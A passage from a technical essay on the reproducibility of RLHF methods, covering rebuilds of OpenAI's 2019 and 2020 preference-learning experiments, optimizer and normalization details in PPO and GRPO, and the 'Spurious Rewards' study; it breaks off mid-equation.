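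The joint test is the hardest part of the analysis to apply when training takes a lot of compute. Shuffling hurricane names a thousand times means 1.7 million regressions, which a computer can manage. Shuffling the preference labels in an RLHF experiment would mean retraining every specification for every shuffle. A comparison of two methods can avoid this retraining by swapping the methods' labels on pairs of finished runs. Even the descriptive part takes a lot of compute. Bell and colleagues used 1,138 hours of GPU time, worth about $775, for their whole paper. The faster PPO run of Ivison and colleagues took 12 hours, so 224 such runs, one after another on the same hardware, would take 112 days. Simonsohn and colleagues advise anyone with too many specifications to draw a random few thousand of them, but even two thousand of these PPO runs would take more than two and a half years.

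## OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 experiments rebuilt from their code

Most teams cannot afford to train thousands of RLHF models to find out which choices matter. Rebuilding one published experiment is much cheaper and uncovers many of the same choices, because anyone rewriting the code has to make each of them. Shengyi Huang, a researcher at Hugging Face (a company that hosts open models and data sets), led rebuilds of experiments from two OpenAI papers that came before InstructGPT and used most of the same method.

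### The original claims

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In the style tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a book with either positive sentiment or vivid description. For each style, labelers made 5,000 comparisons, each time picking the best of four continuations. After training, labelers preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for description. They preferred the sentiment model to one trained against an automatic sentiment classifier 77% of the time.

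The other tasks were to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, with 60,000 labels each. The models became what Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers". They copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news, but skipped greetings and other preamble. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively, and liked the first three sentences of the text even better. In its announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI attributed the copying to the labelers' preference for copied sentences, although it had only asked them to ensure accuracy.

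Ziegler and colleagues were open about how noisy their results were. They left out error bars on one set of results because they had no estimate of the largest source of variance, the randomness between training runs. On Reddit posts, the model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. They report the benefit of collecting labels during training instead of beforehand as 71% in the introduction and 64% in the results table.

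A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) concentrated on the Reddit posts, whose writers had added their own short summaries under the label "TL;DR". Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons and monitored the labelers much more closely. Labelers preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. The 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries were preferred about 65% of the time after an adjustment for length, and Stiennon and colleagues suggested that training with human feedback benefits from scale.

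The 61% against 43% result is a comparative claim, while the suggestion about scale is more general and rested on one final run at each of two model sizes. Using one run per size is understandable, since reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days.

### Getting the 2019 code to run

Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra rebuilt the earlier paper's experiments in Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023). They wanted to get the original program running first so that they could compare their own version with it step by step.

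The experiments were hard to rebuild from OpenAI's public code, *lm-human-preferences*. OpenAI warns in the accompanying notes that the code may no longer work because the company moved its files to another cloud provider. It had only tested the public version on the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, so even a perfect run would not repeat the paper's main experiments. Some of the training data had also become corrupted or disappeared. The Hugging Face team used similar public data sets instead and says this may or may not have changed performance.

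The hardware requirements were just as restrictive. The program splits each large batch across eight GPUs and cannot process it in smaller pieces, so a single GPU runs out of memory, as do eight V100s with 16 gigabytes each. Newer A100s don't work with the old version of TensorFlow, the software library that OpenAI used. That left machines with eight 32-gigabyte V100s, which only Amazon offered, at about $31 an hour.

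On that machine the team got the original program to run, and their own code produced nearly identical learning curves for both style tasks. This is good evidence that they had found the details that matter for those tasks. The curves track quantities such as the reward during training, and the team reported no new human judgements, so they did not retest the 88% and 86%. The settings also differed slightly from the paper's. Both the paper and the code adjust $\beta$ during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, but for sentiment the paper gives a target of 10 and the rebuild used 6.

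### Two optimizers called Adam

Ziegler and colleagues describe a hard-to-miss bug that flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model still wrote fluent English but optimized for what labelers liked least, and by the time its developers woke up, it was producing only sexually explicit text. The most interesting discovery of the 2023 rebuild was much less obvious and isn't really a bug. It concerns Adam, the optimizer in the dispute that Bell and colleagues examined.

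The team moved the program from TensorFlow to PyTorch, the library most researchers now use. Both libraries let the user set Adam's constant $\epsilon$, but the same value has a different effect in each.

Adam's running averages of the gradient $g_t$ and its square are

$$m_t = b_1 m_{t-1} + (1-b_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = b_2 v_{t-1} + (1-b_2)\,g_t^2.$$

Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. Adam corrects this by dividing them by $1-b_1^t$ and $1-b_2^t$. PyTorch makes the corrections and then adds $\epsilon$:

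$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{m_t/(1-b_1^t)}{\sqrt{v_t/(1-b_2^t)}+\epsilon}.$$

Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by $\sqrt{1-b_2^t}$ gives

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{1-b_2^t}}{1-b_1^t}\cdot\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon\sqrt{1-b_2^t}}.$$

TensorFlow uses a shortcut that the inventors of Adam mention in their own paper. It moves both corrections into the learning rate and adds $\epsilon$ to the uncorrected average:

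$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{1-b_2^t}}{1-b_1^t}\cdot\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

The two rules differ only in the last term of the denominator. With the usual $b_2 = 0.999$, the factor $\sqrt{1-b_2^t}$ is 0.03 on the first step, 0.31 on the hundredth and 0.80 on the thousandth. PyTorch therefore starts with a much smaller constant in the denominator and takes larger steps, but its behavior gradually converges on TensorFlow's.

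The gap between the PyTorch and TensorFlow updates depends on the gradient. On the first step, PyTorch moves a weight by $\alpha g/(|g|+\epsilon)$ and TensorFlow moves it by about $\alpha g/(|g|+32\epsilon)$. With $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ and a gradient of 0.01, the moves are nearly the same, at $0.999\alpha$ and $0.97\alpha$. With a gradient of $10^{-5}$, they are $0.5\alpha$ and $0.03\alpha$, so PyTorch moves the weight 16 times as far.

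To measure the effect, the team saved the prompts, answers and rewards from OpenAI's program and trained on them with each version of Adam, including a copy of TensorFlow's rule that they wrote in PyTorch. They recorded the results of the first two epochs:

| Measure | OpenAI's TensorFlow code | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow's rule in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL divergence | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
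| Share of tokens clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

With PyTorch's Adam, PPO's clipping took effect about 4.4 times as often, and the approximate KL divergence was about six times as large. One token's probability rose by 81% instead of 23%. The copied rule brought all four numbers back close to the originals, so the optimizer is almost certainly the cause.

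It is less clear how much this matters by the end of training. Two per cent of tokens is a small share, and with the smallest GPT-2 the two optimizers performed about equally well. The effect was larger with GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. With that model, PyTorch's Adam caused spikes in both the KL divergence and the reward, and in one sentiment run the KL divergence reached 17.5, almost three times its target. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but today's models are far larger than either.

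None of this contradicts Bell and colleagues' finding that $\epsilon$ hardly mattered, because they measured accuracy at the end of training, whereas the table covers the first few updates. Early updates may also matter more in RLHF, since the model generates the answers it is trained on next.

A methods section that listed "Adam, $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$" would look complete and would describe both of the first two columns. Readers could only tell them apart if they also knew the library. (The team found a smaller mismatch of the same kind in the variance. TensorFlow divides by $n$ and PyTorch by $n-1$ unless told otherwise, which is noticeable for nine numbers but not for thousands.)

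### The summaries that did not come back

The 2023 rebuild did not reproduce the summarization results. The team tried running the original code for summarization, but each run took almost four days because the GPUs were idle most of the time, and would cost nearly $3,000 at Amazon's price. Training was also brittle. The reward went up, but the samples looked overfitted, and the team had difficulty getting the smart copying that Ziegler and colleagues had described.

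The failed attempt is weak evidence against the original finding. OpenAI claimed only that particular models showed smart copying, and those models had learned from 60,000 labels that OpenAI collected during training. The public code cannot collect labels during training, and the failed attempt also used replacement data. Still, a rebuild supports the style results but not the summarization results, although both came from the same paper and largely the same method.

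### An unfinished summary scores −1

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, then rebuilt OpenAI's 2020 summarization work. OpenAI had released the labels and enough code to run its smaller models, but not the training code. Huang and colleagues therefore had to combine the paper, the released code and the older 2019 program, and they list 25 details they settled along the way. They worked with open models from the Pythia family, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and used GPT-3.5 instead of people to judge the summaries.

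The reward model reads the whole text, but its score is the output at a special marker that ends the text. Training adjusts only that output. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the outputs at ordinary words are mostly between −7 and −2, while the output at the marker is 0.65. A summary that reaches the length limit without a marker therefore has no meaningful score.

Huang and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's released model always finished its summaries within 48 tokens. They suspected that the training code cut each summary at its first end marker before scoring it, and gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary without one. OpenAI's 2020 paper does not mention such a rule. Huang and colleagues inferred it from the 2019 work, in which Ziegler and colleagues gave −1 to any continuation without a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, so that labelers would see complete sentences.

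The rule can work only if the model has learned to produce the marker. Many programmers also use the marker to pad short texts to a common length, then set the training code to ignore padding. The code then also ignores the markers at the real ends of texts, so the model may never learn to stop. Huang and colleagues avoid this by using a separate padding symbol.

### Normalization against the reference summaries

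A score of −1 is a punishment only if finished summaries tend to score higher. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a constant from all of the reward model's scores so that the human-written reference summaries average 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a summary that scores −1 would lose to one that scores 0 about 73% of the time, since $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$.

With this rule, shifting the scores by a constant can change which model is optimal, because the −1 stays fixed. If finished summaries typically scored −3, the rule would reward a model for never finishing. In two of the printed examples, the 6.9B reward model does score complete summaries from the 1B supervised model that low, at −3.4 and −4.0. That reward model did not train the 1B model, and two examples are too few to estimate the average, but they show that the rule and the normalization have to be chosen together.

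The 2019 program generated texts with the original language model and rescaled their scores to mean 0 and variance 1. The 2020 method sets only the mean, so the same $\beta$ can mean a different penalty for each reward model. In the rebuild, the standard deviation of the scores on validation data was 1.66 for the 1B reward model, 1.36 for the 2.8B and 1.91 for the 6.9B. Relative to the rewards, $\beta = 0.05$ was therefore about 30% weaker at 6.9B than at 2.8B. A comparison between those sizes also compares two penalty strengths, and it is hard to know how much of the difference in quality comes from the penalty.

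### A misprint, or perhaps a variance

The reward model starts as a copy of the supervised model with a new layer on top that turns the model's internal state into a score. Stiennon and colleagues write that the new layer's starting weights came from the normal distribution $\mathcal{N}\big(0,\,1/(d+1)\big)$, where $d$ is the width of the model. Huang and colleagues found $1/\sqrt{d+1}$ in the code instead of $1/(d+1)$, and they call the printed version a typo.

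For the 1.3B model, $d$ is 2,048. The usual functions in TensorFlow and PyTorch take a standard deviation, so anyone who enters the printed value directly will start with weights about 45 times too small. But statisticians often put the variance in that position, and a variance of $1/(d+1)$ is a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, so the paper may well have been right. Nobody could have known which reading to use without the code.

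It is unclear how much a mistake here would matter, but Stiennon and colleagues found that this layer's random starting weights and the order of the data affected their results. They trained each reward model with 3 to 10 seeds and kept the best.

### One learning rate, four seeds

OpenAI's researchers also tried at least seven learning rates each for the supervised models and the reward models. For PPO they relied on "small amounts of experimentation" and a rough extrapolation from model size. The supervised baseline was therefore properly tuned, which makes the 61% against 43% more convincing. They disclose in a footnote that the supervised baselines stored their weights at a lower numerical precision than the PPO models, and that nobody remembered to correct this before the human evaluation. They estimate that this hurt the baselines less than a 20% increase in size would have helped them,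 which is too little to explain the PPO model's win over a baseline ten times as large.

Huang and colleagues dropped the searches and used a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ for every stage and model size. This was lower than all of OpenAI's rates, which ranged from $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for its larger reward model to $6.35 \times 10^{-5}$ for its smaller supervised model. The change supports the general claim, because the method evidently does not need a separate search at each stage. However, they did not vary the new rate, so the rebuild cannot show how wide the range of workable rates is.

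They trained every model with four random seeds and published the failures too. At 1B parameters, two of the four PPO runs went badly wrong. Both ended with higher total reward than the other two, even after the KL penalty. Their KL divergences were about 50 and 85, compared with 18 for OpenAI's 1.3B model. The judge preferred their summaries to the reference summaries less than 20% of the time, because the models had learned to run all their words together without spaces.

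Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same tendency when they deliberately weakened the KL penalty. Summaries improved at first, then got worse while the predicted reward kept rising. In the rebuild, this happened at an ordinary setting and only for some seeds. A team that did only one 1B run might have reported success or failure depending on the seed, though four runs are too few to estimate how likely each outcome was. The failures also mean that averaging all four 1B runs will exaggerate the improvement from 1B to 2.8B.

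The 1B reward models matched the human labels in 63% of comparisons but agreed with the GPT-3.5 judge in only about 40%. Agreement with GPT-3.5 was 73% at 2.8B and 77% at 6.9B. A 1B model could therefore have scored well with its reward model and still done poorly with this judge.

### Reward whitening and length

Before each update, the 2019 code rescales the rewards in the minibatch to a standard deviation of 1 while keeping their average, a step called whitening. Neither the 2019 paper nor the 2020 paper mentions this step, so Huang and colleagues treated it as optional and trained models with and without it.

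With whitening, the judge preferred the model's summaries less often, and the summaries were shorter. When Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, the difference largely disappeared. So a step that neither paper reports changed the headline win rate, and it seems to have done so mostly through length. (Judges tend to favor longer answers, so the lower win rate may not mean lower quality.)

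Rescaling sounds harmless, and the formula suggests why it might not be. If $\bar r$ is the average reward per token in the minibatch and $s$ is the standard deviation, whitening replaces each reward $r$ with

$$\frac{r-\bar r}{s}+\bar r \;=\; \frac{r}{s}+\bar r\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right).$$

The second term is the same for every token, so its total grows with the length of the summary. Suppose all summaries have 40 tokens and the only reward is a score of 3 at the end. Then $\bar r = 0.075$, $s \approx 0.47$, and the second term is about −0.085 per token, while the final score has grown from 3 to about 6.4. On the original scale, ten more tokens lower the total reward by about 0.4 points, which is enough to make a model more concise. This is a plausible explanation for the shorter summaries but not an established one, because the term's sign reverses if the average reward is negative, which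 is possible early in training.

### What the papers, the code and guesswork supplied

| Source of the detail | 2019 experiments | 2020 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| In the paper | Score of −1 without a full stop in the right place; rewards rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1; no dropout | Reference summaries average 0; $\beta = 0.05$; value model starts from the reward model |
| Only in the code | Whitening of rewards; TensorFlow's version of Adam; value model's output layer starts at zero | Which reading of the initialization formula is right |
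| Guessed or substituted | Replacements for the lost data | Score of −1 without an end marker; repeated use of the same posts; whether to whiten rewards |

These categories are not always clear-cut. PPO trained on a million summaries in the 2020 work, but the data set for supervised training has only 116,722 posts. Huang and colleagues made what they call an educated guess that OpenAI had gone through those posts repeatedly, and their own training did so about 8.6 times. They knew the 2020 paper extremely well but missed a detail in an appendix. Stiennon and colleagues used a larger set of 287,790 posts for reinforcement learning, since that stage needs no reference summaries. With 5% set aside for validation, a million summaries takes about 3.7 passes through this set, so Huang and colleagues were right that OpenAI reused posts but had the wrong set of posts.

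Some details remained unclear even with the code. In 2023 the Hugging Face team wrote that OpenAI's 2020 code stops generating at the end marker. A year later, Huang and colleagues wrote that it probably continues to a fixed length and discards the text after the marker. Both procedures produce the same summary, so the difference matters little here.

### How far the rebuilt result goes

The main result held despite the guesses. Larger supervised models came closer to the reference summaries on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap. Larger reward models predicted human choices more accurately, with accuracies of 63%, 67% and 69% from the smallest size to the largest. The judge preferred the summaries of larger PPO models more often, choosing those of the best 6.9B model over the reference summaries nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8B and 6.9B models also beat OpenAI's released 1.3B model.

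Huang and colleagues changed the base models, the learning rates, the judge and (by accident) the set of posts used in OpenAI's experiment, and results still improved with model size. This supports the general claim considerably better than the original two runs could, at least for summaries of Reddit posts. An exact copy would have shown only that the original numbers were not a fluke. The rebuild is not fully independent, because it used OpenAI's human comparisons and would have carried over any systematic fault in those labels.

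The support for the exact numbers is weaker. No human raters compared the new models, so the win rate of nearly 80% cannot be compared with OpenAI's 61%. Half the runs failed at the size closest to OpenAI's smaller model, so a small RLHF model may not reliably beat a much larger supervised one. The whitening experiment shows that one optional line of code can change a win rate while the quality at a given length stays about the same. Readers can rely on this work to judge whether RLHF improves summaries and whether larger models do it better, but to interpret a gap of a few points between its win rate and a rival method's, they first need to know how both programs handled rewards and length.

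## Normalization and clipping in PPO and GRPO

Reward whitening is one of several steps where a reinforcement learning program rescales values or clips them at a limit. PPO code may rescale or clip probability ratios, value predictions, rewards and advantages. GRPO rescales the rewards in each group of answers.

### One token through the clip

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, each token's term in PPO's objective is the smaller of $\rho_t A_t$ and $\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\, A_t$, where $A_t$ is the token's advantage and $\rho_t$ is its new probability divided by its old one. Suppose the ratio is 1.8, about the largest that the Hugging Face team recorded with PyTorch's Adam. If $A_t = 1$, the term is the smaller of 1.8 and 1.2, which is 1.2. This is a constant, so its gradient is zero and the term stops raising the token's probability. If $A_t = -1$, the term is the smaller of −1.8 and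 −1.2, which is −1.8. This is the unclipped value, which still changes with the model, so training lowers the token's probability. When the ratio is below 0.8, a token with a negative advantage has no gradient and one with a positive advantage does.

The clip only blocks updates that would move a token's ratio further outside the range. It doesn't bring back the ratio of a token with a positive advantage that has overshot. A ratio can overshoot in one large step, or because updates for other tokens change the weights they share. Right after the model generates a batch, every ratio is exactly 1, so the first update is the same with or without clipping. A program that makes only one update per batch therefore never clips a ratio, whatever value of $\varepsilon$ its paper reports.

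### Limits on values, rewards and advantages

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, listed nine additions in OpenAI's standard PPO code that the PPO paper had left out or mentioned only in passing. One is value clipping. The paper trained the value model to minimize the squared difference between its prediction $V_\theta$ and a target $V_{\text{targ}}$. The code uses

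$$L^V = \max\Big[(V_\theta - V_{\text{targ}})^2,\; \big(\mathrm{clip}(V_\theta,\, V_{\text{old}}-\varepsilon,\, V_{\text{old}}+\varepsilon) - V_{\text{targ}}\big)^2\Big].$$

If the old prediction was 0.5, the target is 1.0 and the new prediction is 0.9, the squared error is 0.01 for the new prediction and 0.09 for its clipped value of 0.7. The loss uses the larger error, which is constant, so this example stops changing the prediction until the next batch.

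The code uses the same $\varepsilon$ for value clipping as for the probability ratio. A limit of 0.2 on the ratio means 20% in every experiment, but the value limit is in units of reward, so changing the scale of the rewards changes how strongly value clipping acts. A value limit of 0.2 is loose when rewards run from 0 to 1 and very tight when they run from −10 to 10.

Rewards have their own treatments. Reward scaling divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running total of rewards. Reward normalization and clipping also subtracts the mean $\bar r$ and cuts off the result at a limit $\delta$:

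$$\tilde r = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma_r},\, -\delta,\, \delta\right).$$

The choice of $\delta$ can matter a great deal. If the scores are roughly normal, $\delta = 5$ changes almost nothing, while $\delta = 0.3$ clips about 76% of them, leaving little information beyond whether an answer was above or below average.

Advantage normalization applies the same rescaling to the advantages in a minibatch, usually without a limit:

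$$\hat A_t = \frac{A_t - \mathrm{mean}(A)}{\mathrm{std}(A)}.$$

Advantage normalization subtracts the minibatch mean, so some tokens will get negative advantages even when every answer in the minibatch scored higher than the value model predicted.

### PPO against its predecessor

PPO replaced trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits each update by capping the KL divergence between the old and new policies. Many researchers credited PPO's better results to its clip. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by training simulated robots with both algorithms, with and without the additions. They trained at least 80 agents for each figure and measured total reward.

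| Version | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without additions | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

Researchers had usually compared the first row with the last. In that comparison, PPO leads by 501, 470 and 220 points on the three tasks. Without the additions to either algorithm, PPO leads by 99 and 88 points on two tasks and trails by 56 on the third. Most of its advantage therefore came from code that had little to do with its central idea.

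Engstrom and colleagues go further and conclude that the choice of algorithm has no significant effect once the additions are the same, but their results don't quite support that. With additions, TRPO beats PPO by 28% on the humanoid task, and the 95% confidence intervals are far apart. Some of this lead may come from tuning, because they used PPO's additions unchanged from OpenAI's code but searched for the best combination for TRPO and also gave it a schedule for its KL limit.

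They also trained PPO without the clip, again searching for the best additions. It scored 2,867, 2,371 and 831, better on every task than PPO with the clip and no additions. Compared with PPO that had both the clip and the additions, it did about as well on the humanoid but scored 425 points lower on the walker despite the extra search, so the clip probably helps there. Even in runs with clipping, the largest ratios regularly exceeded $1+\varepsilon$.

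A separate experiment, a small multiverse analysis, covered all $2^4 = 16$ combinations of four additions, with a search over learning rates and five seeds for each. Reward scaling, the network's starting weights and a falling learning rate had large effects, but value clipping did not.

These results provide little evidence about the size of any effect in RLHF, since the robots' networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, the simulator supplied exact rewards, and there was no reference model. The results are useful mainly as a precedent, because the field had credited a gain to the wrong part of a program for about three years.

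### Which combinations converge under a learned reward

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) ran similar tests on RLHF itself, using a Chinese language model with 7 billion parameters and a reward model trained on human comparisons.

In Zheng and colleagues' plain PPO runs, the training loss settled and the reward rose, but people and GPT-4 did not find the answers better. The model had found patterns that the reward model scored too highly. Its answers grew longer, and it became more certain of each word. Zheng and colleagues recommend watching length, certainty and KL divergence during training, because this kind of collapse does not show up in the reward or loss.

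They then added one operation at a time. Reward scaling, which had mattered a lot for the robots, made no visible difference. Reward normalization with clipping made training steadier, and so did a strict limit on normalized advantages. But the stability was temporary: even at $\delta = 0.3$, KL divergence and the other measures kept drifting upward, and Zheng and colleagues expect that longer training would have led to the same collapse. Looser limits gave higher rewards late in training, but the researchers warn that higher rewards did not mean better answers.

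Changing the clipping limit on PPO's probability ratio had little effect. Only a KL penalty or an entropy bonus kept training stable for long, and changing the bonus's limit by 10% made runs fail. Engstrom and colleagues could not have found that the KL penalty matters, because they trained robots without a reference model.

Zheng and colleagues found that operations on the advantages conflicted with operations on the value function. Of the two configurations that converged, one combined reward scaling with value clipping, and the other normalized and clipped only the rewards and advantages. Zheng and colleagues therefore advise against mixing the methods, but they do not explain the conflict. One plausible reason is that value clipping can keep the value model's predictions out of date, so the advantages contain more of its errors, which normalization then scales up to full-sized updates.

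The paper's final recipe, PPO-max, matches neither configuration. It normalizes and clips the rewards and clips the value loss. It also adds a KL penalty and trains the value model before PPO begins, which may be why it remained stable for 10,000 steps. Testing each operation separately, as most ablations do, would have revealed little about whether this combination would work.

The advice is stronger than the evidence for it. Zheng and colleagues ran most of these tests on a subset of their Chinese data, stopped before the models reached their best, and present the results as training curves instead of final scores. On English prompts about harmful topics, people preferred PPO-max to the supervised model 62% of the time and preferred the supervised model 5% of the time. That comparison supports PPO-max as a whole but doesn't show how much any one operation contributed.

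### Dividing by the group's spread

GRPO has no value model to clip, but it builds normalization into the advantage. Most of the research on this step uses verifiable rewards, where a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If a fraction $p$ of the group is correct, the mean is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

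For a group of eight, this gives:

| Correct answers | Correct / wrong, with division | Correct / wrong, without division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 / −0.38 | 0.875 / −0.125 |
| 2 of 8 | 1.73 / −0.58 | 0.75 / −0.25 |
| 4 of 8 | 1 / −1 | 0.5 / −0.5 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38 / −2.65 | 0.125 / −0.875 |

When only one answer in the group is correct, it gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each correct answer when half the group is correct. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a difficulty bias, because very hard and very easy questions gain weight relative to questions of medium difficulty.

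*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to these methods, overstates the effect of dividing by the standard deviation when it describes nearly decided groups as dominating the update. In a group of eight with $k$ correct answers, the absolute advantages add up to $2\sqrt{k(8-k)}$, which is 5.3 for one correct answer and 8 for four. Without the division, the totals would be 1.75 and 4. Dividing raises the total for a group with one correct answer from 44% to 66% of the total for a group with four, but it remains smaller.

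Another way to understand the division is to ask what the model is now maximizing. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) sets out the answer for large groups. Leaving clipping aside, GRPO raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the average success rate $p$. The slope of that function is

$$\frac{d}{dp}\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{p} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

which is 2 at $p = 0.5$ and about 10 at $p = 0.01$. An extra percentage point of success therefore counts five times as much on a question that the model solves 1% of the time as on one it solves half the time. This is a defensible goal for someone who cares about hard problems, but it is a different goal from raising the average score, and average scores are what papers usually report.

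Small groups can bias GRPO's advantage estimates. If a model solves a question 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer, and the model learns nothing from them. Any group with a correct answer has a measured success rate of at least 12.5%, far above the true rate, and GRPO computes the advantage from this inflated rate. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error without removing it.

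Liu and colleagues also identified a length bias. GRPO's original formula divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets a penalty of 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens and 0.001 if it has 1,000. Because longer wrong answers get a smaller penalty per token, training may make answers longer without making them more accurate. Their version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), drops both this division and the division by the standard deviation of rewards.

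Removing GRPO's divisions by standard deviation and response length also changes the scale of the loss, which makes a fair comparison with the original difficult. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that dropping the standard deviation shrinks advantages nearly threefold in a group of eight with one correct answer, and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128. Dropping the division by length multiplies the loss by roughly 1,000 to 30,000. Adam cancels most of a uniform change in scale, but a KL penalty in the loss or a cap on gradient size does not adjust to the new scale. A team that removes both divisions and keeps every other setting may also have changed the relative strength of its KL penalty.

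### Conflicting advice

Researchers have proposed many other such changes, and *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) points out that different papers recommend conflicting solutions to the same problem. For example, GRPO's inventors divide by the standard deviation, but Liu and colleagues advise against it. The study compared several of these techniques on reasoning tasks. Normalizing within each group worked robustly under every reward setting it tried, while normalizing across the whole batch gave steadier improvement when the rewards were on a larger scale. Subtracting the group's mean but dividing by the batch's standard deviation did better still.

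The mixture is attractive because it keeps the size of the updates independent of the units of the reward without changing the relative sizes of advantages in different groups. For example, take a batch of two groups of eight answers, with one correct answer in the first group and four in the second. The standard deviation of all 16 rewards is about 0.46, so a correct answer gets an advantage of 1.89 in the first group and 1.08 in the second. The ratio between them is 1.75, the same as with no division, compared with 2.65 under ordinary GRPO.

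*Tricks or Traps?* also found that a technique's effect can depend on the task. Leaving out answers that hit the length limit made models more accurate on short and medium reasoning problems but helped little on very long ones. Researchers who tested only one kind of problem could reasonably have concluded either that the technique works or that it makes little difference.

These findings only partly apply to human feedback. Reward model scores are continuous, so a group's standard deviation measures how far apart the scores are instead of how hard the question is. Suppose eight answers to a prompt are almost equally good, and their scores differ by a few hundredths because of noise in the reward model. GRPO scales those differences up to the same spread as in a group where some answers are clearly better. This cannot happen with verifiable rewards, because eight equally good answers all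 get the same score.

Dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards has one benefit in RLHF. Doubling every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, so the reward model's scale no longer affects the balance between reward and KL penalty. But that balance now varies from prompt to prompt, depending on the spread of each group's scores.

### Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

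In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a measured gain comes from the reward by replacing the reward with a worse one. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with GRPO and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. Its accuracy before training was 49.4%.

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
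| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Random, 1 or 0 with equal probability | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, but only for some models. Llama and OLMo models mostly failed to improve with random rewards, and some got worse.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to an increase in answers containing Python code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its answers and made up the output, since it had no means of running the code. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. (One of their tables gives 35.0% for answers without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If accuracy had stayed the same within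 each group, that shift would have added about 10 percentage points, roughly half of the gain.

Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points with no training. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team reports that a prompt unrelated to mathematics raised the score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. That is close to the 21.4 points gained from random rewards, so much of that apparent gain may come from a poor starting prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu list *Spurious Rewards* among papers whose baselines they question, and argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat the improvement that better prompting gives without training.

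This criticism doesn't undermine the practical warning against testing new rewards mainly or only on Qwen models, as many papers had done. Shao and colleagues tried two such methods on ten models and found that they worked consistently on Qwen but often had no effect elsewhere. One of the methods trains on a single example. Its inventors' published Qwen2.5-7B model scores 71.2% on MATH-500, compared with 54.8% in the rerun by Shao and colleagues, who suggest that the difference may be due to their leaving out a term that rewards varied output.

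### How clipping could turn noise into a signal

Random rewards should teach a model nothing on average. GRPO's advantages have a mean of zero, and if the reward doesn't depend on the answer, each token is as likely to get a positive advantage as an equally large negative one. This holds even if most of the answers are correct, because most of the answers that get a reward of zero are then correct too.

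Shao and colleagues propose that the clip breaks this balance. At a ratio of 1.8, as in the example above, a positive advantage has no effect and a negative one still pushes down. The average push is therefore downward. Below 0.8 it is upward. If $\mu$ is the average size of the positive part of the advantage, random rewards give an expected gradient of

$$\mu\,\nabla_\theta \rho_t \times
\begin{cases}
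+1 & \text{if } \rho_t < 1-\varepsilon,\\
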